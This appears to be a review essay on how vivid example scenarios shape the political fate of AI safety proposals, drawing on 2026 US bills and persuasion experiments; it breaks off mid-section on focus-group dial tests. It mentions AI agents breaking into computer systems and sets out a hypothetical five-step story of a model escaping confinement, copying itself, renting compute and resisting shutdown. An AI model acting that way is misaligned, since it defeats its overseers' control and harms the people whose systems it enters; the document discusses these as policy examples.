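# How Vivid Example Scenarios Shape the Political Fate of AI Safety Proposals

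## What example scenarios do in a policy debate

People who ask a government to fund an AI safety program or pass an AI law usually explain it with an example scenario, a real, staged or invented case that shows what the proposal is for or what it might do. In July 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for bets on political events in the Middle East, one day after two senators told the press that traders could bet on terrorist attacks (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). In September 2026, by contrast, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used an example to support their bill to assess and monitor AI systems, citing recent break-ins by AI agents as they pressed for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

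### Terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. It does not specify whether these are the developer's, the user's, a community's or society's. Newcomers will struggle to picture anything from that definition, which is a good part of why advocates use example scenarios. The worst scenario they have in mind is usually loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

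Many of the proposals apply only to frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses that each of these systems can perform a wide range of tasks. The same model may write software, answer questions about viruses and keep a lonely teenager company, so a law about frontier models has no obvious example in the way that a law about bridges has a collapsing bridge. Advocates have to choose which of these uses to show their audience.

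That choice frames the issue by putting one aspect of it first, such as security, jobs or children. In the communication scholar Robert Entman's account, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, framing means defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. Hawley and Blumenthal did all four in a few lines of their letter: computer infrastructure is in danger, rogue AI agents are the cause, the industry's own evaluations are not good enough, and Congress should legislate.

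In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) sorted American messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 into three frames: innovation (growth and productivity), competition (the contest with China) and ethics (bias, rights, accountability, safety). Members of Congress used the innovation frame in roughly 28% of their 1,477 Twitter messages on AI, the ethics frame in about as many, and the competition frame in 13%. Schiff adds that a separate AI safety frame has since become more prominent.

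Vividness is the degree to which a message is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. A message can become more vivid without changing its frame. "AI agents may gain unauthorised access to critical systems" and the invented example "an AI agent got into a hospital's records overnight and nobody noticed until morning" both frame the issue as one of security, but only the second is vivid.

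Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, regardless of which side they take. Entman uses the word differently, to mean prominence within a text. In politics, how important an issue is to people often matters more than which side they take, because a large majority can favour a rule without punishing anyone who drops it.

### Five kinds of example

Advocates draw on five kinds of example, and opponents attack each at a different point.

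- A demonstration is a live or recorded showing of what an AI system can do, arranged for an audience. It can establish that something is possible. It cannot establish uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the system than with other available sources. For that, researchers need a baseline, such as people working with the internet alone, and Bengio and colleagues call such a comparison an uplift study.
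- A staged test is an experiment in which researchers build an artificial situation to see whether a model misbehaves. The evidence concerns what the model does when it has the chance, which a demonstration of ability leaves open. The standing objection is that the researchers wrote the situation.
- A narrative forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development might go, offered as a prediction. Its writers can connect causes that no past event has yet brought together. Every step they add is also one more place to be wrong.
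- A real incident is harmful or unauthorised AI behaviour that affected people or systems outside a test. Opponents can no longer call the behaviour hypothetical, so they argue about how bad it was and whether anything worse would follow from it.
- A named victim is an identifiable person who came to harm, with a face and often a family willing to testify. Such a case probably carries the most feeling and has the narrowest reach. The story of one child and one chatbot bears directly on chatbots for children and hardly at all on loss of control.

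These kinds of example overlap. A staged test becomes a real incident if the model gets into a stranger's computers, and a real incident may be presented at a hearing through the story of one person it hurt. The Policy Analysis Market is hard to classify because its sample bets illustrated the program itself rather than a danger. They most resemble a demonstration, but of the proposal instead of an AI system. A press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat among the events on which the market's website planned to take bets. Opponents of any proposal concrete enough to illustrate can likewise choose which example of it people remember, even though its supporters choose the example of the danger.

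### Four things "political fate" can mean

An example may change one of four outcomes without changing the others. Attention, the easiest to get, includes news stories, hearings, letters, and mentions in speeches. Support is agreement, which shows up in voter polls and lists of co-sponsors. Content is what the proposal would require, of whom, and with what penalty. Survival to enactment means that a bill becomes law or that an agency keeps funding a program.

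In September 2026, AI safety legislation drew much attention but soon stalled. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week or so. Nineteen days later, the Senate's bipartisan talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, expected no committee action before the November election.

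The content of proposals still changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. A few months earlier, they write, politicians had offered only vague statements that something must happen. None of the three bills was law, and only one had a Republican backer. Whether the year's examples "worked" therefore depends on whether the outcome measured is the content of proposals, Republican support or passage into law.

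### The path of a US bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* sets out the stages a bill goes through. A new bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The majority party's leaders control the schedule on the House floor, while the Senate considers a bill only if nobody objects or the chamber votes to proceed. Senators can prolong debate on most questions until three-fifths of them, usually 60, vote to end it. Opponents can demand those 60 votes both before debate on the bill begins and before the final vote. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each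 chamber, and Congress rarely succeeds.

An example can help a bill past one of these hurdles but not the next. In mid-September 2026, talk of AI danger had Republicans and Democrats working together, a necessary first step toward 60 votes. But Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that the president, the final hurdle, remained opposed to regulation.

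Most bills fail without anyone voting against them. According to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?*, members of the Congress that began in January 2025 had introduced 17,500 bills by December 2, 2026. Of these, 149 (less than 1%) had become law, 87.3% had gone to a committee and never come out, and only 71 had lost a floor vote. The usual obstacle is therefore a committee chair with other priorities, which is a real argument for using examples that win attention.

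The same figures are a reason not to infer much from a single failure, since a bill with no vivid example behind it would most likely have died too. Counting bills also understates how often ideas survive. A committee chair may bring a new draft to markup in place of a member's bill, and language from the dead bill can reappear under another number. That matters for any AI bill of late 2026, because bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends in January 2027.

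The Defense Department could end the Policy Analysis Market alone, and did. Enacting the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take a series of decisions, some by people who don't want such a law. So the contrast between 2003 and 2026 is only partly due to one example being damaging and the other helpful.

### Evidence that an example mattered

Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence of an example's effect. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message with or without the example, then compare the average answers. They often report the effect as the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose worry about AI averages 4.3 on a seven-point scale with the example and 4.0 without it, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect is then 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 SD. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and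 0.5 medium.

Random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between groups, which none of the other methods can do. But the participants are usually members of the public who answer within minutes, hear from no opposing lobbyists and have nothing at stake. Their answers show only their opinions. Researchers can't run the same experiment on the Senate, because it can't consider the same bill both with and without the example.

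Participants' own accounts are more direct evidence of why a decision was made. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. In the 2003 release, Wyden said he was glad that the Defense Department "chose to heed my concerns." But both are public statements by politicians who stood to gain from making them. Senators will cite recent events to support a bill they already want, and will want credit when a program they campaigned against ends. Private interviews are better evidence, though people don't reliably know what changed their own minds.

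Journalists rely most on timing to link an event to a bill. On July 23, 2026, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. The headline, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, suggests that the hack led to the bill, but the order of events is equally consistent with an office having a draft ready and waiting to release it. Timing is even weaker evidence when several things happen at once. Hawley and Blumenthal pointed to the break-ins, while Solender, writing about the same week, credited the "doomsday warnings" of current and former employees at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI with reviving several other bills.

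Statistics can strengthen this kind of evidence but can't remove its weaknesses. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI alongside the 1,477 from Congress, and used time-series models to test whether the volume of public messages predicted the later volume of congressional ones. It did for AI in general and for the innovation frame, but not for the ethics frame, where many people would expect the public to have the most influence. Schiff also cites Barberá and colleagues (2019), who looked at 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, so even the positive result may be specific to AI or to those years. Congress posted fewer than ten messages a week on average, which is little data to split among three frames. Schiff warns that methods like these can do little more than suggest possible causes. They also measure only attention,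 which is far removed from legislative action such as marking up a bill.

The most direct way to show that an example shaped a law's content is to trace words from the example into the text. Researchers look for details that drafters would be unlikely to have written otherwise, such as a phrase from a hearing or a duty that would have prevented the case in the news. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills of December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision may be a response to the example of an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's website. It may also have come from earlier bills or legal scholarship, since liability for harm to outsiders is an old idea that drafters could have included without such an example.

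Word tracing can also miss real influence. The Congressional Research Service explains that members and their staff typically take a proposal to nonpartisan attorneys in the Legislative Counsel's office for help drafting it as legislation. Because statutes are general, much of what made the example vivid disappears in drafting. A provision that began with a break-in at one company may become a duty on every developer above a certain size, with no mention of the break-in.

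## How a concrete case changes a person's judgement of risk

Before an example scenario can affect a bill, it has to change how likely, bad or close a danger seems to someone. Psychologists have proposed several ways a single case could do this, most of them between 1973 and 2007. Later, larger experiments confirmed some of the original results but not others, so the textbook account of why vivid examples persuade is only partly reliable.

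### Cases that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. They asked people whether certain letters, such as K, occur more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. Most chose the first. K is more common in third place, but words that begin with K are much easier to recall. The result is solid, and FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an open-science network's atlas of replications, records a repeat with about 2,900 people that found the same bias, with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

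The evidence is weaker for dangers than for letters. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes, and they suggested that unbalanced news coverage might be the reason. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed their data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths disproportionate coverage in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about seven to one. People's estimates instead tracked how many such deaths they could recall in their own social circles.

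Heavy coverage of one AI incident may not, by itself, make people think such incidents are common. But, as Pachur cautions, it may still raise their concern even when it doesn't change how common they think such incidents are.

The three samples also had only 204 people in total. People know of strokes and car crashes in their own circles, but almost nobody knows a victim of an AI system that escaped control, so they have less personal experience to weigh against the news when they judge that risk.

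### Detailed stories

People make a conjunction error when they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. This is an error because the part comes true whenever the whole story does. Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals for it in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

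The invasion probably had this effect because it supplied a cause, which forecasters who read only about a break in relations had to think of themselves. The gap was smaller for a question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters rated 0.22% likely on its own and 0.36% likely when combined with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people think of a price rise even when the question doesn't mention one. If so, the details that most increase a story's estimated probability are causes that the audience would not have thought of. Most people have never considered how an AI system might get out of its developers' control, so a storyteller can supply many such causes.

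Suppose an advocate tells a story in five steps. An AI model finds a flaw in the software that confines it, copies itself to an outside server, earns money online, rents more computers, and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. Give each step an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the story so far then falls with each step:

- after one step, 80%
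- after two, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- after three, 51%
- after four, 41%
- after five, 33%

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe, even though each detail lowers the chance that the whole story is true. A listener who finds every step plausible will probably put that chance closer to 80% than 33%.

Opponents can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the 33% as the probability of the outcome, when it is only the probability of one sequence leading to it. If the outcome still has a 25% chance of happening when a step in the sequence fails, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 50%. A narrative forecast with many dated steps, such as AI 2027, can therefore be almost certain to get details wrong and still be right about the outcome.

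Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known test of this error with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked how many of 100 people like her would be "bank tellers" and how many would be "bank tellers and feminists". The average answers were about 10 and 19, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. The error did not appear with a second profile, of a rebellious, artistic man called James, for which participants expected an average of 18 Republicans and 15 Republican artists. Whether detail misleads people seems to depend a good deal on the case.

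Whether people judge a detailed case to be more likely than a general one also depends on how they work through the numbers. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, only 31% did.

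### Feelings about a danger

A person asked how dangerous a technology is may instead answer the easier question of how they feel about it. Slovic and colleagues call this the affect heuristic. It predicts that someone who learns only that a technology is risky will also think it less useful, because the bad feeling affects both judgements. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others reported this pattern in 2000, and *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people from the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a text about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated both again.

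The pattern held, except that reading that a technology's benefits were low did not make it seem riskier. Reading that its risks were high, for instance, lowered ratings of its benefits. Efendic and colleagues add that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling connects judgements of risk and benefit, since people may have reasoned from one to the other.

An example of AI's dangers can also make people think AI is less useful. That helps a proposal to restrict AI, but may hurt a request for money to build safer AI. Opponents can use the same effect against a proposal. For example, someone disgusted by a sample bet on an assassination may conclude that a prediction market would produce little useful intelligence, without having heard anything about its accuracy.

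Strong feeling may also lead people to focus on how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect and argued that it pushes governments to act on frightening but remote dangers. In a founding experiment, reported in Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), participants would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay about $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 fine and about $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

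FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists one replication, by the multi-laboratory project Many Labs 2, and it failed. The project tested whether emotionally attractive outcomes gain appeal when they are uncertain, and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (−0.08 SD). It did not test frightening outcomes, so the result bears only indirectly on fear. Still, critics who say that a vivid catastrophe makes the public forget the odds have less evidence than the idea's fame suggests.

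### Absorbing stories and named victims

A reader absorbed in a story, picturing its events and caring what happens next, has little attention left for arguing with it. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling the story fact or fiction made little difference. But readers who become absorbed may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this comparison can't by itself show that absorption changed anyone's mind.

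Randomly assigning people to see a story gives a better test. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that people cause climate change but did not know of the government's recent progress on it. A factual video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law of 2022, had little effect on participants' belief that government responds to citizens, raising it by only 0.07 standard deviations (SD). Some participants then watched a five-minute, openly fictional cartoon about a young woman whose dog has died in a heatwave. She rallies people to a march, and a climate bill passes. The cartoon raised the belief by another 0.5 SD. Only 9% of participants were Republicans, so the result is weak evidence of how people who oppose the policy would respond to such a story.

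*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that donors give more to a single identifiable victim than to victims described by statistics. It also found that teaching people about this inconsistency led them to give less to the identifiable victim and no more to the others. Charities and campaigners adopted the main finding, usually called the identifiable victim effect, as settled.

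Later studies have given the finding little support. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records a replication by Maier and colleagues that found an effect of zero to three decimal places. Other researchers repeated a related experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov with 1,835 participants, compared with 120 in the original. Participants could help either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the names and pictures nor the number of children, nor any combination of the two, affected how much people would give or how distressed they felt. A meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments) by Lee and Feeley had already put the average correlation at 0.05, and a later correction for unpublished failures reduced it to 0.002.

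In these experiments, researchers asked strangers to donate a few dollars. A bereaved parent who testifies before a committee may have an influence that the experiments don't measure, but advocates can no longer cite them as proof of it.

### Vividness and fear on average

*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 paper by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, reviewed the early experiments, most of which showed no advantage for the vivid version of a message over the dull one. Comparisons of stories with statistics have had mixed results. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

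Fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in order to make people act, have a better record. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments with about 27,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.29 SD on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. However, *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper on vaccination messages, cites an older meta-analysis in which fear changed behaviour as long as people believed they could protect themselves. It also describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed parents images of sick children to convey the risks of not vaccinating. The images instead strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

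Behaviour is harder to change than opinion, and researchers measure it less often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

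One reason may be that fear doesn't drive action as directly as campaigners assume. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses Roy Baumeister's theory that emotion works mainly as feedback. A driver who is frightened while overtaking on a bend thinks over the decision and learns not to repeat it. Someone who hears a frightening story about AI has usually made no such decision and has no obvious habit to change. Specialists still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

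### The As-If Machine experiments

Most of this research gives every participant the same story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories about the participant's own life. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. An AI system then wrote an opening in which they encountered a policy problem. It worked out how the problem might affect them and, as they wrote the rest, suggested short continuations that they could accept or ignore.

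The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group, the personalised group, wrote about a 14-month wait for a specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that train doctors. A second group read a story from earlier research about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third used the same writing system as the first, but for an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the same three-group design for a cyberattack on satellites, and the story for its second group came from a NATO workshop. The researchers measured attitudes to policy and felt closeness, meaning how relevant and easy to imagine the risk seemed in the participant's own life. The figures below show how much higher the personalised group scored than each of the others, in standard deviations (SDs).

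| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but the change in attitudes differed. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite cybersecurity. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. In line with this explanation, the personalised story moved attitudes by 0.32 SD relative to the written one among participants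 who knew little about science funding, but made almost no difference among the rest.

Some of the gap between the experiments may come from the attitude questions rather than the firmness of participants' opinions. The researchers changed the questions between experiments and did not vary firmness at random. In the first experiment, they asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade and what share of federal spending should go to medical research. A story about a delayed appointment gives little reason to revise either answer. In the second, they asked about the importance of satellite security, spending on it, and willingness to oppose politicians who would cut it, all of which are much closer to the story.

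Subtracting one row of the table from another gives the effect of the written stories relative to unrelated writing, which matters to advocates who have only an ordinary written story. The stories made readers feel closer to the issue, by 0.44 and 0.52 SD, but changed their views on policy little, by about −0.06 and 0.13 SD.

Absorption contributed less than Green and Brock's work suggests. In a statistical model of both experiments, closeness accounted for most of the measured link between the personalised story and attitudes, and absorption added almost nothing on its own. The model is based on correlations, so it can't establish causation.

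The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for finding the science story effective and for finding it ineffective. In the satellite experiment, participants most often complained that the story was implausible; one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Others said the story described the disruption to their lives without explaining how the attack caused it or how policy could prevent it.

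### When opinions follow feelings

A trial on climate change found stronger feelings but no change in policy views. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report on two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Others read the same material as an AI-written letter in the voice of a person living in 2050, or of their own child, whose name and age they had supplied.

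Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on how many parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. On a seven-point scale of policy support, the differences from the report group were −0.01 for the stranger's letter and −0.05 for the child's. Fear, hope, guilt and motivation to act did not rise either. The letters did make the better future seem less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points out of seven, though Powdthavee and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. Their main analysis left out parents who had not read both futures, and the report group kept more of its members than the letter groups did, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

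The letters and the satellite stories both used AI to make a distant risk personal and concrete. Their different results fit the idea that a vivid case changes policy views mainly where people have not yet settled them. American parents have heard about climate change for decades, whereas few people have an opinion on satellite security. The satellite stories also gave many participants new information as well as a new feeling. About a third of the favourable comments in that experiment described discovering a dependence or weakness they hadn't noticed, such as how much they relied on card and phone payments.

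Whether people believe something can be done also seems to matter. The climate cartoon, which ended with a march that helped to pass a law, made viewers feel more hopeful and motivated. The letters made success look less likely. On this evidence, an AI example that explains a danger and then shows a specific rule preventing it should win more support for the rule than a more frightening example that ends in catastrophe. Experiments with AI risk messages can test this directly.

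If firm opinions are the main obstacle, vivid examples should work best on obscure AI questions, such as who should test a model before release, and become less effective as the political parties take sides. Even an example that moves people to act may not lead them to contact a legislator. Viewers of the cartoon gave 19% more to climate lobbying groups and were 54% more likely to look for a march nearby, but Page and colleagues did not detect an increase in emails to Congress.

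## Which AI risk scenarios move the public: the experiments

Advocates of AI safety laws disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone, since that is what worries them most. Others prefer to talk about lost jobs and children harmed by chatbots, because they expect talk of extinction to put listeners off. Critics of both groups object that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Researchers have tested parts of all these positions, usually in studies of existential risk, which includes human extinction and any similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

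### Extinction headlines and present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes this line and responds to it. If the editors were right, reading about extinction should make people care less about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York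 Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, they also seemed to distract people from present harms. Those who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Based on the published p-value, the true effect there was probably between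 a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so extinction headlines could still distract people, but only a little. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals, who can worry about two things at once. If a committee uses its only AI hearing of the month to discuss loss of control, it can't use that hearing to discuss biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

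Another version of the complaint is that extinction talk advertises AI's power, attracts investment and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Neither argument rests on an experiment, and an experiment on a legislature's agenda would be hard to run.

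### Ranking messages against each other

The best-known evidence that extinction messages leave people unmoved comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

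They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Participants did this 15 times, so each saw every message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3). The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appears 3,500 times and people pick it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, its score is (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2.

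MaxDiff makes people pick the best and worst messages, whereas many people call everything important on an ordinary rating scale. Because every best pick comes with a worst pick, the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are, and one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would win people over. MaxDiff therefore measures relative appeal and can't show whether any message changed someone's mind.

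Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children scored more evenly than those on any other theme, so an advocate's choice of wording matters less with that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored between those about children and existential risk, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

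Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could sharply lower its average. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did this to the mental health theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best and worst about equally often. Extinction might also have scored better with three different messages. Trippenbach and colleagues did try several styles of message within each theme and found that the theme mattered more than the style. Direct statements of risk about jobs and children did better than storytelling, so telling a story doesn't always help.

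Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score of existential risk to people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these habits affect how people think about AI. A Clearer Thinking survey on 16 AI issues also qualifies the third explanation, since respondents worried more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. People can therefore be concerned about risks that seem remote from their daily lives, though that remoteness may well keep them from acting.

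The low score of catastrophic examples disappears when people don't have to choose between scenarios and the catastrophe is a specific one. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by federal law. They described five cases and asked whether the AI company should face major fines or penalties. Nationally, the shares of voters who said yes were:

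- 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide
- 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist
- 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant
- 58% if it caused a major error in a legal case
- 43% if it gave a student incorrect study help

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI as for a child's death. The survey can't show whether that is because they judged each case on its merits or because a power plant is easier to picture than the end of humanity.

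### Fear, hope and support for regulation

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a randomised experiment on persuasion with 1,200 Americans, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they got out of control. One article focused only on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

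The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and the differences between their effects were not statistically significant. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

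So the best tone may depend on the remedy. Readers have to believe that a regulator can work before they want one, much as viewers of the climate cartoon responded to a march that ended in a law. Support for a pause mainly requires alarm. But Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also cautions that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

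Articles about everyday risks can also increase support for regulation. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words, which covered either AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education or its risks in the same areas. On seven-point scales, the risk article made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

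The benefits article improved expectations by 0.40 points, but it did not reduce support for regulation. Opponents of an AI bill who promise cures and prosperity may therefore make people like AI more without making them want fewer rules. Each article covered several topics, so the experiment can't show which topics mattered.

Frightening pictures seem to add little to the effect of text. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier framing experiment, compared a text presenting AI as a Pandora's box with one presenting it as social progress. Readers of the progress text were more supportive of AI. The accompanying images, which included menacing AIs from films, did not affect opinions.

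### A real case in place of a warning

Few voters can judge whether an AI system could escape control, so advocates often cite people who build such systems. The research firm Engagious tested this approach with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, one in late July and one in August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

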